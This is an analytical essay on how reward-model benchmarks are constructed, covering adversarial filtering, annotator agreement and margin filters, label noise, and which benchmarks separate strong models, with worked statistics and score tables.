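The three filter models also did badly on Agent-RewardBench, with averages of 38.5, 44.8 and 49.2%, three of the four lowest among the twelve models. They are small and might have done badly anyway, but Pixtral-12B came last despite being larger than several models above it. Yet Pixtral had the highest score, 76.5%, on one of the seven scenarios, finding elements on a screen. Agent-RewardBench chose pairs by comparing them with others for the same query, so where all of a query's pairs were easy for Pixtral, it may have judged even the hardest correctly.

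Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the effect much more systematically. They used AFLite to filter four language datasets with each of 18 language models in turn, then compared the rankings of all 18 models before and after. When the filter and the tested model started from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose. (The weakest models had nowhere to fall.)

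The rest of the ranking also depended on the filter. On MNLI, another inference dataset, where chance is about 33%, most models scored between 80 and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Phang and colleagues point out that this could make the ranking unstable even without any bias against particular models. If most of the remaining items are too hard for every model, the models are guessing on many of them, and a few lucky guesses can change the order.

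HellaSwag is at best a weak counterexample. BERT-Large was the filter and still had the highest score, 47.3%, but it was also the strongest model available, so filtering could have reduced its lead without eliminating it. It had also trained on thousands of HellaSwag questions before the test, which gave it a chance to correct its mistakes, whereas reward model benchmarks usually test models without such training. Phang and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence, although their models were classifiers from before 2022 and none was a reward model.

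Filtering only part of a benchmark can also distort conclusions about what models are bad at. Li and colleagues conclude that judges' main weakness is perception rather than reasoning, because error rates exceed 67% for pairs about whether an object exists or what it is, compared with 41.8% for reasoning pairs. But perception pairs were included only if four models failed them, while reasoning pairs had no such requirement. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on hallucination than on reasoning. The conclusion might still be right, but testing it would require perception and reasoning pairs selected in the same way.

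### Progress that comes from the selection

A new model can score much higher than a filter model without being any better. Suppose two models each judge 80% of a pool of answer pairs correctly and make unrelated errors. If the benchmark keeps only the pairs that one model failed, that model scores zero and the other scores 80%. Real models share many of their errors, so the gap will be smaller, but a model will still score higher if its errors differ from the filter's.

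This makes it hard to interpret improvements on VL-RewardBench. Li and colleagues report that training LLaVA-OneVision-7B to judge answers raised its accuracy by 14.7 points. A slightly different version of the same model was one of the four filters, so almost any training that changed its judgments would have moved its score up towards 50%. A second method, which trains the model to compare two answers directly, raised overall accuracy by 9.2 points but accuracy on reasoning pairs only to 60.0%, from 57.1% in the main results. Some of the improvement on the filtered pairs may well be real, since there was more room for it. Measuring accuracy on random pairs from the same datasets, before and after training, would help separate real improvement from the effect of filtering.

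On SWAG, BERT improved on earlier models partly because it could detect artifacts that the filter models couldn't. A hard benchmark can therefore quickly become easy when a new kind of model arrives, even if the new model isn't much better at the skill the benchmark is supposed to test.

### Using several filter models

Requiring several unrelated models to fail an item should reduce the penalty for any one of them, and it makes the item more likely to be hard for other models too. Men and colleagues found that pairs that were harder for their three filter models were also harder, on average, for the remaining models. They were right to leave the filter models out of this comparison, because including them would have almost guaranteed the result.

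However, this remedy makes the labelling problem worse. In the example with 1,000 pairs, suppose a pair is kept only if two filter models, each with 90% accuracy and independent errors, both fail it. Only about 10 correctly labelled pairs survive, along with about 40 mislabelled ones, so 81% of the kept pairs are mislabelled. Real filter models share some errors, which lets more correctly labelled pairs through, but unanimous failure is still a strong sign of a bad label. Phang and colleagues also suggest combining several filters, but warn that this wouldn't solve a similar problem they found: filtering favours items on which human annotators disagree.

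Benchmark makers can also check for a penalty by testing models that had no part in the filtering. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares 15 models from the five families used as filters with three general-purpose models from other families. The concern there was that the overlap might raise the filter families' scores rather than lower them. The same comparison would work for reward models, although a difference in average scores could also mean that one group is better. Measuring the difference on unfiltered items as well would account for any such gap in ability.

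### Checking the labels again

The fourth step has to remove most of the bad labels that the third step collects. In the example with one 90% filter, reviewers would have to catch 40 of the 45 mislabelled pairs, without throwing out any good ones, just to get back to the original pool's 5% error rate. This is hard to do because the pairs are selected to be unusually difficult.

Reviewers will probably do better if they choose an answer without seeing the existing label, since it is easy to accept a label that looks reasonable. In VL-RewardBench, three annotators examined the existing labels and two more checked the pairs that remained. On a sample of 100 pairs, their agreement averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but another careful reader might still dispute some of the labels.

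HellaSwag's repeated checks are the best evidence here that collecting fresh labels can work. But deciding whether a sentence is a sensible ending is much easier than finding a subtle mistake in a long answer, so fresh labels are likely to be less reliable where reward models most need testing.

### Keeping the middle band

Benchmark makers can also discard the items that filter models fail most consistently, since these are the ones most likely to have a wrong label. To see how this works, imagine 1,000 pairs and six independent verdicts on each. In 900 pairs, one answer is clearly better and the label is right. In 50, one is clearly better but the label is reversed, and in the last 50 the answers are equally good. Each verdict is right 90% of the time when there is a better answer and is a coin toss when there isn't. On average, the pairs would fall into these groups:

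| Verdicts that match the label | Correctly labelled | Reversed label | No better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (hard) | 0.0 | 44.3 | 5.5 |
| 2 to 4 (middle) | 102.8 | 5.7 | 39.1 |
| 5 or 6 (easy) | 797.2 | 0.0 | 5.5 |

Almost all the reversed labels are in the hard group, so dropping that group removes most of them. But the middle group contains most of the pairs in which neither answer is better. These pairs make up 5% of the pool and 26% of the middle group, and even a perfect reward model can do no better than chance on them.

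Real pools contain good pairs of varying difficulty, so the hard group would also include some valuable items. Agent-RewardBench seems to keep some of that group, so it depends on its reviewers to find the reversed labels. Its filter models also judge each pair in both orders. A model that always prefers the first answer gets one of its two judgments right on every pair, which pushes pairs towards the middle of the difficulty range whatever their real difficulty. A pair can therefore look moderately difficult because the answers are close or because the filter models are poor judges.

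### Dropping only the obvious cases

*PRMB*, the benchmark of counselling dialogues, avoids many of these problems because it does not require models to fail its items. It kept pairs with "moderate quality gaps" and discarded rejected answers that were trivially poor. It also removed answers that were much longer or shorter than the real counsellors' replies. Because these criteria depend on the answers themselves, they do not make mislabelled pairs more likely to be selected or put any model family at a disadvantage from the start.

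The resulting scores look more natural than those on VL-RewardBench. All 16 models got between 65 and 86% of the pairs right, so none scored below chance, but the best and worst were still 21 points apart. A later check by practising therapists also mostly supported the labels. The comparison with VL-RewardBench isn't controlled, because the benchmarks differ in subject, in the models tested and in how the researchers produced the rejected answers.

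The main weakness of *PRMB*'s rule is that it is vague. *PRMB* doesn't give a threshold for a moderate gap or explain how the gap was measured, so another team couldn't apply the same rule to a new pool. By contrast, anyone with the pool and the filter models can repeat adversarial filtering.

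## When is a human preference firm enough to count as the right answer?

For most chatbot requests, no answer key or unit test can show which of two answers is better, so benchmark makers have to ask people, who often disagree. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons, while OpenAI's training labellers agreed with each other on 72.6%.

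Such disagreement causes the 60 to 70% ceiling on older preference test sets, and it is one reason Lambert and colleagues gave the section made of those sets only 11% of the weight in the final RewardBench score. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) left that section out and averaged the other four when reporting RewardBench scores.

Benchmark makers can instead keep human labels and filter them. An agreement filter keeps a pair only if the annotators agree on the better answer, while a margin filter keeps it only if they rate one answer clearly higher. Both filters make the labels more reliable, but they also change the mix of pairs in the benchmark.

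### How disagreement caps accuracy

A reward model that always recognises the better answer still loses a point whenever the label is wrong, so its accuracy equals the share of correct labels. Agreement rates give only a rough idea of that share. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, 63% agreement would mean that 63% of the crowd workers' labels were right. If both groups made independent errors equally often, each would be right about 75% of the time, because two such annotators agree with probability

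a² + (1 − a)²

where a is the chance that each is right. As long as the researchers were at least as reliable as the crowd workers, the ceiling lies somewhere between 63 and 75%.

A reward model can exceed the ceiling by learning to predict the annotators' mistakes if those mistakes follow a pattern, such as a preference for long answers. UltraRM-13b and PairRM, which did well on RewardBench's older sets, had been trained on other data from the same collections.

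Disagreement doesn't explain all the low scores on those sets. The best of the leading models got 75.3%, but Qwen1.5-72B-Chat got 42.3%. Random label errors pull scores towards 50% but not below it, so Qwen probably rated answers lower for some feature that the annotators consistently preferred.

### Three votes instead of one

Suppose three annotators judge each pair, and each is independently right with probability a = 75%. The majority is right with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a), or 84%. All three agree with probability a³ + (1 − a)³, so a filter that requires unanimity keeps 44% of the pairs, and 96% of their labels are right. The table shows how three reward models would score if their errors were independent of the annotators'.

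| Label | Pairs kept | Always right | Right 90% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 100% | 75.0% | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| Majority of three | 100% | 84.4% | 77.5% | 70.6% |
| Unanimous | 44% | 96.4% | 87.1% | 77.9% |

Unanimous labels make the scores easier to interpret and widen the gap between the second and third models from 5 points to 9. But collecting single votes on more pairs is a more efficient way to rank reward models, because the extra pairs more than make up for the noisier labels. With 3,000 votes, a benchmark would separate those two models more reliably by collecting one vote on each of 3,000 pairs than three votes on each of 1,000, whether or not the pairs with split votes are dropped.

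Frick and colleagues use single votes in the human preference part of PPE. They took 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover 20 models and more than 121 languages, though over half of the pairs are in English. The researchers sampled the votes so that each model would appear about equally often, and removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations. They left ties out of the accuracy calculation. Each pair has only one vote, so agreement between voters can't be measured, and the highest accuracy a reward model could reach is unknown.

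Frick and colleagues also use the votes to rank the 20 models and check whether a reward model's choices produce the same ranking. Each model appears in about 1,600 pairs, so random errors largely cancel out, but tastes that most voters share still affect the ranking.

The calculation for three annotators also depends on the annotators making independent errors. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) found that human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time. Extra votes would correct many of the remaining mismatches if they were random slips, but annotators who lacked the same knowledge could all agree on the wrong answer, and the pair would pass the filter.

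Pairs also differ in difficulty. Suppose annotators are right 95% of the time on half the pairs and 55% on the other half, which still averages 75%. The majority is now right only 78% of the time. The filter keeps 56% of the pairs, and 92% of those have the right label, but 77% of them are easy pairs. Only about a quarter of the hard pairs survive, and more than a third of those have the wrong label. An agreement filter therefore improves the average label mainly by removing hard pairs, and does much less to improve the labels on the hard pairs it keeps.

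### Dropping slight preferences

A margin filter can work with a single annotator. Suppose an annotator perceives the true quality gap plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true gap is 0.67, the annotator picks the better answer 75% of the time. Keeping only pairs with a perceived gap of more than 1 in either direction leaves 42% of them, and 89% of those labels are right. The same rule keeps 84% of pairs with a true gap of 2 but only 33% of pairs with a true gap of 0.25. The filter therefore raises the average quality gap among the pairs it keeps. RewardBench did this more crudely by pairing MT Bench answers rated 10 with answers rated 1.

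HelpSteer2-Preference combines the two kinds of filter. It is mainly a training set, with 352 pairs held out for validation, but a benchmark maker could use the same rules. Three to five annotators compared each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They could reject both answers as invalid but couldn't call a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage sitting on the fence. The researchers then

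1. kept the three most similar scores for each pair
2. dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points, which removed 10% of the pairs
3. averaged the three scores, rounded to the nearest whole number, and dropped the pair if the result was 0, which removed 22% of the rest

That left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the original number. The scale has no zero, so the only mixed votes that survive the second step are combinations of −1 and 1, and these all round to 0. The three retained annotators for every remaining pair therefore prefer the same answer.

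However, the three are unanimous partly because the first step removes dissenters. If five annotators give −3, −1, 1, 2 and 3, the three closest scores are 1, 2 and 3. The pair passes with an overall score of 2, although two of the five preferred the other answer and one of them thought it much better.

The published agreement figures have the same weakness. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.489 for the raw scores, 0.843 after the first two filtering steps and 0.878 after the third. Removing the scores that disagree most is bound to raise agreement among the rest, so the increase mostly reflects the filtering, and the raw figure is a better measure of how much people agree.

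HelpSteer3-Preference, a later collection by Wang and colleagues, uses nearly the same rules on a larger scale. It has 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, including people with science degrees for the science questions and software engineers for the code. Kappa after filtering is 0.890. The release includes pairs with an overall score of 0, but the researchers didn't train on them.

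This collection also shows a problem with fixed margins. One company's annotators judged the general, science and code pairs, and most often rated an answer "better". Another company's annotators judged the multilingual pairs, and more often chose "slightly better". The researchers suspect that the companies train their annotators differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. A rule that dropped slight preferences would remove many more of the multilingual pairs, possibly only because a different company annotated them.

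The margin between two answers also depends on whether annotators rate them separately or compare them directly. HelpSteer2 annotators rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, then compared the two. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A filter based on the separate ratings would have discarded those pairs as ties.

### Asking a narrower question

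Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement without discarding any data. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired expert annotators at $250 an hour for *Multimodal RewardBench*, which tests how well models judge answers to questions about images. In early trials, all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time. Some had marked answers down over details that couldn't be determined from the image, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

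The researchers then told annotators to consider only major errors and omissions, and unanimity rose to 75%. If annotators err independently, the increase corresponds to each annotator being right 91% of the time instead of 85%, and the majority being right 98% of the time instead of 94%. When annotators compared two answers, the share of cases without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. However, the labels no longer reflect small faults, so detecting them doesn't raise a reward model's score.

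For general prompts, annotators judged whether each answer was correct and then which was better. If the majority found one answer correct and the other incorrect, the pair went into a correctness set of 623 pairs. If the majority found both correct or both incorrect, it went into a preference set of 654. Pairs were dropped from the comparison when the annotators split three ways or most called a tie.

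All eight judges that Yasunaga and colleagues tested scored higher on the preference set than on the correctness set. GPT-4o, for example, scored 69.0% on preference and 62.6% on correctness. Llama 3.2 11B was only 3 points behind GPT-4o on preference but 19 points behind on the whole benchmark. Matching people's preferences seems to have been easier for these models than finding factual mistakes, at least with ties and disputed pairs removed.

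People judged the answers in only 2,421 of the benchmark's 5,211 pairs. The rest, such as those for short questions with a known answer, use existing labels.

### Labels that people only check

Human labels are expensive, so some benchmark builders generate labels another way and have people check a sample. Zhou and colleagues labeled RMB's pairs using GPT-4's grades and kept only pairs whose grades differed by less than 2.5 but were not equal. This is the reverse of a margin filter because it removes pairs with wide gaps. That makes the benchmark harder, but it also leaves a larger share of pairs whose labels could easily be wrong.

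Three annotators then judged 200 pairs, with no ties allowed. They agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. If people and GPT-4 made independent errors equally often, 75.4% agreement would mean about 86% of the helpfulness labels were right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.8% on these pairs, close to that ceiling and higher than the annotators' agreement with the labels. At this level, a further gain could mean a model judges more like GPT-4, not more like people. Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about some of RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs. They think the GPT-4 labels on those pairs favour reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments.

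For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also had their annotators judge RewardBench pairs. Agreement with the labels was 89.1% for harmlessness, 74.8% for helpfulness and 72.4% for Chat Hard. The Chat Hard figure is surprising because most of those pairs come from LLMBar, whose own annotators agreed with each other 94% of the time. LLMBar's annotators chose the answer that better followed the instruction. Zhou and colleagues' annotators may have given more weight to other qualities, and if so, much of the difference comes from what the annotators were asked to judge rather than from the pairs.

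In *PRMB*, the chosen answer is a counsellor's original reply, and the rejected one comes from a language model told to introduce a subtle therapeutic fault. Three licensed practitioners judged 200 pairs and preferred the counsellor's reply 86, 92 and 94% of the time. All three made the same choice on 84% of the pairs, and a majority preferred the counsellor's reply on 96%.

If these percentages are exact, only one breakdown fits them. All three practitioners supported the label on 160 pairs, and one dissented on 32. On the other 8, all three preferred the answer labeled worse. Those 8 labels are probably wrong, and an agreement filter based on the practitioners' votes would have exposed them, since a unanimous vote against a label is as informative as one for it. But a 4% error rate is low, and the best reward model, at 86%, still has plenty of room to improve.

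| Data | Who decides the label | Reported agreement | Pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | One user | None | Ties, when calculating accuracy |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 3 to 5 annotators | Kappa of 0.489 before filtering, 0.878 after | About 30% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 annotators | Kappa of 0.890 after filtering | Wide disagreements, share not given |
| Multimodal RewardBench, general prompts | 3 experts | 75% unanimous on correctness | Three-way splits and majority ties, share not given |
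| RMB | GPT-4, with 3 people checking 200 pairs | 75.4% and 78.0% with GPT-4's labels | Grades 2.5 or more apart |
| PRMB | The way the pair was built, with 3 practitioners checking 200 pairs | 86, 92 and 94% with the label | Trivially poor rejected answers, share not given |

These figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which dataset is more reliable. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but the percentages don't. Some figures also measure agreement between annotators, while others measure agreement with a label.

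### What annotators disagree about

The three-annotator calculation treats a minority vote as a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether that is true, using individual votes from two datasets, MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

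The researchers read samples of these disputed pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

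One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer took 356 words and the other 53, so people would understandably differ over which was better. Another user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One answer described what such a server is like and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input, both of which are reasonable readings of the request.

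Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error. The evidence supports this, although the categories are a matter of judgment. When three of the researchers sorted the same pairs, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6.

If annotators disagree mainly because their tastes differ, hiring more careful annotators won't remove the ceiling on accuracy. A reward model that perfectly predicted the majority's choice would still disagree with many individual voters. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, then one of the leading models on RewardBench, scored 65.1% on MultiPref when Zhang and colleagues tested it against every annotator's vote.

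*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes have no preference, and sometimes have only a weak one that can depend on how the question is asked. It adds that researchers don't yet have tools for telling these cases apart. An agreement filter helps only partly. If three annotators with no preference choose at random between two answers, they will all pick the same one a quarter of the time, and the pair will pass the filter with an arbitrary label.

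### What filtering favours

Keeping only the pairs on which annotators agree can make a common preference look nearly universal. If 80% of people prefer the longer of two equally correct answers and three annotators label each pair, the majority will favour the longer answer in 90% of all pairs and in 98% of the unanimous ones. The unanimous labels then barely reflect the 20% of people who prefer shorter answers, and a reward model that favours shorter answers too will fail nearly all of those pairs.

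Requiring unanimity can also remove good test items. Errors played a part in 14 to 24% of the disputed pairs, and in some of these one annotator may have noticed a mistake that the others missed. Such a pair would be a demanding test of a reward model. Having an expert review the pair would be better when the dispute is about facts, while dropping it makes more sense when the dispute is about taste.

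Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommend, for reasons of fairness rather than noise, that general benchmarks for language-model judges use only pairs on which annotators largely agree. When people disagree about whether a model should refuse a prompt, for example, a developer may reasonably choose a consistent policy of refusing, and a benchmark that always favours compliance would penalise that choice. They found such a preference for compliance in WildBench, where a language model judges answers to real users' prompts. Of the 50 prompts their method flagged as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge preferred the complying answer in all 21.

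A benchmark could also keep disputed pairs without declaring a winner, by testing whether a reward model's scores distinguish them from pairs people agree on. Ideally, the model would give the two answers similar scores when people are divided and clearly different scores when they agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using the score gap to pick out the divided pairs. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so their score gaps did not help identify divided pairs. Models trained to predict a spread of opinions instead of a single score reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

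### Preference or checkable correctness

Malik and colleagues chose not to use human preferences as labels in RewardBench 2. They accept that preference labels have benefits, but object that such labels turn subjective choices into targets for reward models to optimise. Their benchmark tests skills such as mathematics and following precise instructions, for which a right answer usually exists. In the safety domain, where opinions differ, they tried to keep to cases that users were unlikely to dispute. The Ties domain accepts every correct answer instead of asking annotators to pick a favourite.

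The case for human preference is strongest when no program can verify the quality of an answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, which depends on creativity, pace and plot. Frick and colleagues add that votes from real users reflect how people use language models, and that thousands of voters are less likely to impose one person's bias than a single expert or a language model. Frick and colleagues can also collect new votes at any time, which keeps the models current and reduces the risk that reward models have trained on the test.

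An answer key doesn't remove the need for human judgment either. For the knowledge and mathematics pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, Yasunaga and colleagues started with answers whose final result matched the key, then had three experts read the reasoning, and the experts found flaws in about 40% of them. Whether reasoning has flaws is a more definite question than which answer someone likes, which is probably why the researchers could ask for a yes or no.

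When correctness can be checked, it is a better basis for labels than human preference, because the labels limit the achievable accuracy less and failures are easier to interpret. But a benchmark made only of such items would ignore much of what users want from a reward model, including tone and a suitable level of detail. Frick et al. and Yasunaga et al. both include correctness and preference labels and report results for each separately. This is more informative than a single average, since a reward model that predicts human preferences well but judges facts poorly can get the same average as one with the opposite strengths.

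## Which designs tell strong reward models apart?

A set of items can separate weak reward models well even though every strong one scores about 97% on it. Another set can be hard for all of them but have too few items to rank them. To find out which designs separate strong models, we need those models' scores, preferably from the same models on every benchmark.

### The best scores

*Skywork-Reward-V2* tests its eight reward models on all the main benchmarks. The last column of the table below gives the scores of its experimental model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, which was trained on 26 million curated pairs plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed. An asterisk marks a score that comes from the model's own developers. The early scores are the best at release where known, and otherwise those of a strong model from around that time.

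| Benchmark | Construction | Chance level | Early score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pairs from many sources, including planted bugs and off-topic answers | 50% | 90.4 (ArmoRM) | 97.8* |
| RM-Bench, overall | Right and wrong answers, each in three styles | 50% | 70.1 (Skywork 8B) | 96.0* |
| RM-Bench, Hard | The wrong answer has the more elaborate style | 50% | 46.6 (Skywork 8B) | 93.5* |
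| JudgeBench | One model's right and wrong attempts | 50%, or 25% for judges | 79.3 (o1-preview) | 83.4* |
| RMB | Many models' answers, graded by GPT-4 | 50% for pairs, at most 33% for lists | 73.8 (GPT-4o) | 89.3* |
| PPE, human preference | Two models' answers, labelled by one user's vote | 50% | 67.7 (GPT-4o) | 79.8* |
| PPE, correctness | One model's right and wrong attempts | 50% | 69 (Athene-RM-70B) | 87.2* |
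| RewardBench 2 | One good answer against three bad ones in five of six sets | 25% in those five | 82.1 (LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B) | 86.5* |

There is some outside support for the RewardBench 2 score. Malik and colleagues list the standard version of the model, trained without the reversed pairs, at 84.1%, exactly what its developers report. (The version of their paper at the ICLR 2026 conference calls the benchmark *RewardEval*.)

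The other scores call for more caution. The standard Llama version scores 92.8% on RM-Bench and 77.3% on PPE's human votes, while a version based on Qwen3-8B scores 82.6% and 70.6%. The two models are about the same size and were trained on the same 26 million pairs. Llama may be the better base model, but the pairs came from more than 40 public sources, so it is worth checking whether they overlap with the tests.

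Newer models often score lower than older ones. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench and calls this the state of the art. Its comparison leaves out the Skywork V2 models, one of which also starts from Qwen3-8B and scores 93.7% and 82.6%. Among the models it does include, ArmoRM scores higher on RewardBench, at 90.4%, and the *RIGHTDIFF* model leads only on RM-Bench and on the average of the two benchmarks.

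Scores with the same name are not always comparable either. Skywork's 83.4% on JudgeBench is an average that weights the four subjects equally. By that measure, OpenAI's o3-mini, judging at its highest reasoning setting, is ahead with 86.2%. If every pair counts equally, as in the original JudgeBench results, Skywork leads by 81.7% to 80.9%. The order changes because o3-mini got all 42 code pairs right, and code makes up a quarter of the score when subjects are weighted equally but only an eighth when pairs are.

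RMB has a similar problem. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports 78.0% for its own model and 73.8% for GPT-4o. The 78.0% covers only pairs, while GPT-4o's figure must include the harder lists, since GPT-4o scored 81.4% on the harmlessness pairs alone. The paper's model averages about 70% across pairs and lists, so it is probably behind GPT-4o.

For RewardBench 2, *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each four-answer item into three comparisons, which makes its results hard to compare with official ones. A judge that guesses on each comparison has a 12.5% chance of getting all three right, compared with a 25% chance of guessing the best of four answers. This lower baseline may explain why two of the models tested in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* scored only 9.4% and 10.0% on the precise-instruction set.

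### Spread in RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 allows a fairer comparison because it tests the same models on sets built in different ways. Malik and colleagues list the 21 leading models, of which 15 are reward models and six are language models acting as judges. The table leaves out the Ties set, whose score is not a simple share of items. The standard deviation measures how far the models' scores typically are from their average, and the standard error is the typical sampling error in one model's score.

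| Set | Rejected answers | Items | Range | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | Failed attempts by one model | 160 | 35.0–66.3 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| Mathematics | Natural wrong solutions | 183 | 61.7–89.8 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Factuality | Natural and planted errors | 475 | 67.4–87.2 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Focus | Answers to altered prompts | 495 | 80.5–98.4 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
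| Safety | Help with requests the model should decline | 450 | 88.1–96.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Scores vary most on the two sets made entirely from natural failures, partly because they lie nearer the middle of the scale. In the safety set, a refusal is so easy to tell from three answers that comply that every leading model scores at least 88%, which leaves little room for differences.

But the sets with the widest spread are also the smallest. With 160 items, a score near 50% has a standard error of 50/√160, or about 4 points, so its 95% margin is about 8 points either way. Scores of 41.9% and 44.4% on precise instructions differ by four items. If we set aside the judges and the leading Skywork model, the other 14 reward models score between 35.0 and 50.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Sampling error alone could produce most of that. (It matters somewhat less than these figures suggest,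 because all the models answer the same items and partly share the luck of the draw.)

Focus has the largest spread relative to its standard error, at about four to one, compared with two to one for precise instructions and mathematics. Much of that spread comes from the difference between judges and reward models, so it does not by itself show that off-topic answers are the best design for telling leading models apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best mathematics score and the worst Focus score. Mathematics and Focus scores have a correlation of −0.50 across all 21 models, but about 0.27 among the 15 reward models. The correlation between precise instructions and mathematics is 0.74 across the 21 models.

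Some of the spread may also come from the judges' instructions. Yue and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash judging instructions for each domain, developed on 100 items from that domain. On the remaining items in the five sets, its average score rose from 68.3 to 86.8%. That gain of 18.5 points is larger than the 11.6-point gap between the first and last of Malik and colleagues' 21 models. In safety, the score rose from 68.0 to 96.4%, presumably because the instructions covered which requests a model should decline according to the benchmark.

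On RewardBench the same method added only 4 points. Knowing the labelling rules seems to help more on RewardBench 2 than on the older benchmark, at least for this judge. The judge's 76.1% on precise instructions is higher than any score in the range above, but Yue and colleagues had only 60 items left to test it on after setting aside 100 for development, so the standard error is about 5.5 points.

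### A test with models of known size

The spread of scores among unrelated models can reflect differences in preference as well as ability. A better check is whether a benchmark separates models that should differ in ability. The Skywork V2 models based on Qwen3 suit this check because they share a model family and training data but range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives their developer-reported accuracy by number of parameters.

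| Test | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.2 | 90.3 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 8.5 |
| RM-Bench, Easy | 90.3 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 91.9 | 1.6 |
| RM-Bench, Normal | 78.0 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 85.7 | 7.7 |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 54.8 | 59.7 | 67.9 | 70.1 | 15.3 |
| JudgeBench | 67.6 | 72.9 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 5.8 |
| RMB | 74.5 | 78.1 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 6.7 |
| PPE, human preference | 65.3 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 5.3 |
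| PPE, correctness | 68.3 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 6.8 |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 58.2 | 65.8 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 21.6 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 49.1 | 9.1 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 77.0 | 5.4 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 84.4 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 9.6 |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | 79.4 | 88.5 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 17.0 |
| RewardBench 2, Ties | 34.0 | 48.7 | 67.4 | 72.9 | 38.9 |

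Ties has the largest gain by far, followed by factuality, Focus and RM-Bench's Hard comparisons. Precise instructions had the widest spread among the 21 leading models but gains only 9.1 points here, about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference between two models. The Easy comparisons hardly separate these models, because even the smallest one scores 90% when style favors the chosen answer.

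The largest model scores a little over 5 points higher than the smallest on both PPE's human votes and RewardBench 2's mathematics set. Because PPE has 16,038 pairs and the mathematics set has only 183 items, that gain is about ten standard errors on PPE but barely more than one on the mathematics set. A large set of noisy labels can therefore rank models more reliably than a small set of carefully checked ones, although PPE's ranking measures agreement with voters.

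The off-topic answers in Focus are evidently a good way to find weak reward models but a poor way to rank the best ones. Focus separates the two smallest models from the others, but the 4B and 8B models both score about 96%. Among the nine reasoning reward models in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, most of which are weaker on Focus than the 21 leaders, scores run from 29.1% to 84.6%, a wider range than on any of the other six sets that the comparison takes from RewardBench, RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench.

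This check covers only one family of models, and a larger model is not necessarily a better judge of everything. Scores on Factuality probably rise so much with model size because larger models know more facts. A set whose scores rise little could still measure something worthwhile that does not depend on size.

### Do the benchmarks agree?

A benchmark's design seems to have little effect on how it ranks the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench is 0.96, almost as high as the 0.97 between RewardBench 2 and RewardBench.

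But the three models trained on reversed preferences inflate both figures. They score 6.1%, 22.1% and 41.4% on RewardBench 2, while the other 14 score between 49.8% and 72.6%. The table gives the correlations with RewardBench 2, calculated from the published scores, before and after removing these three models.

| Compared with RewardBench 2 | All 17 models | Without the three weak ones | 95% interval |
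|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.72 to 0.97 |
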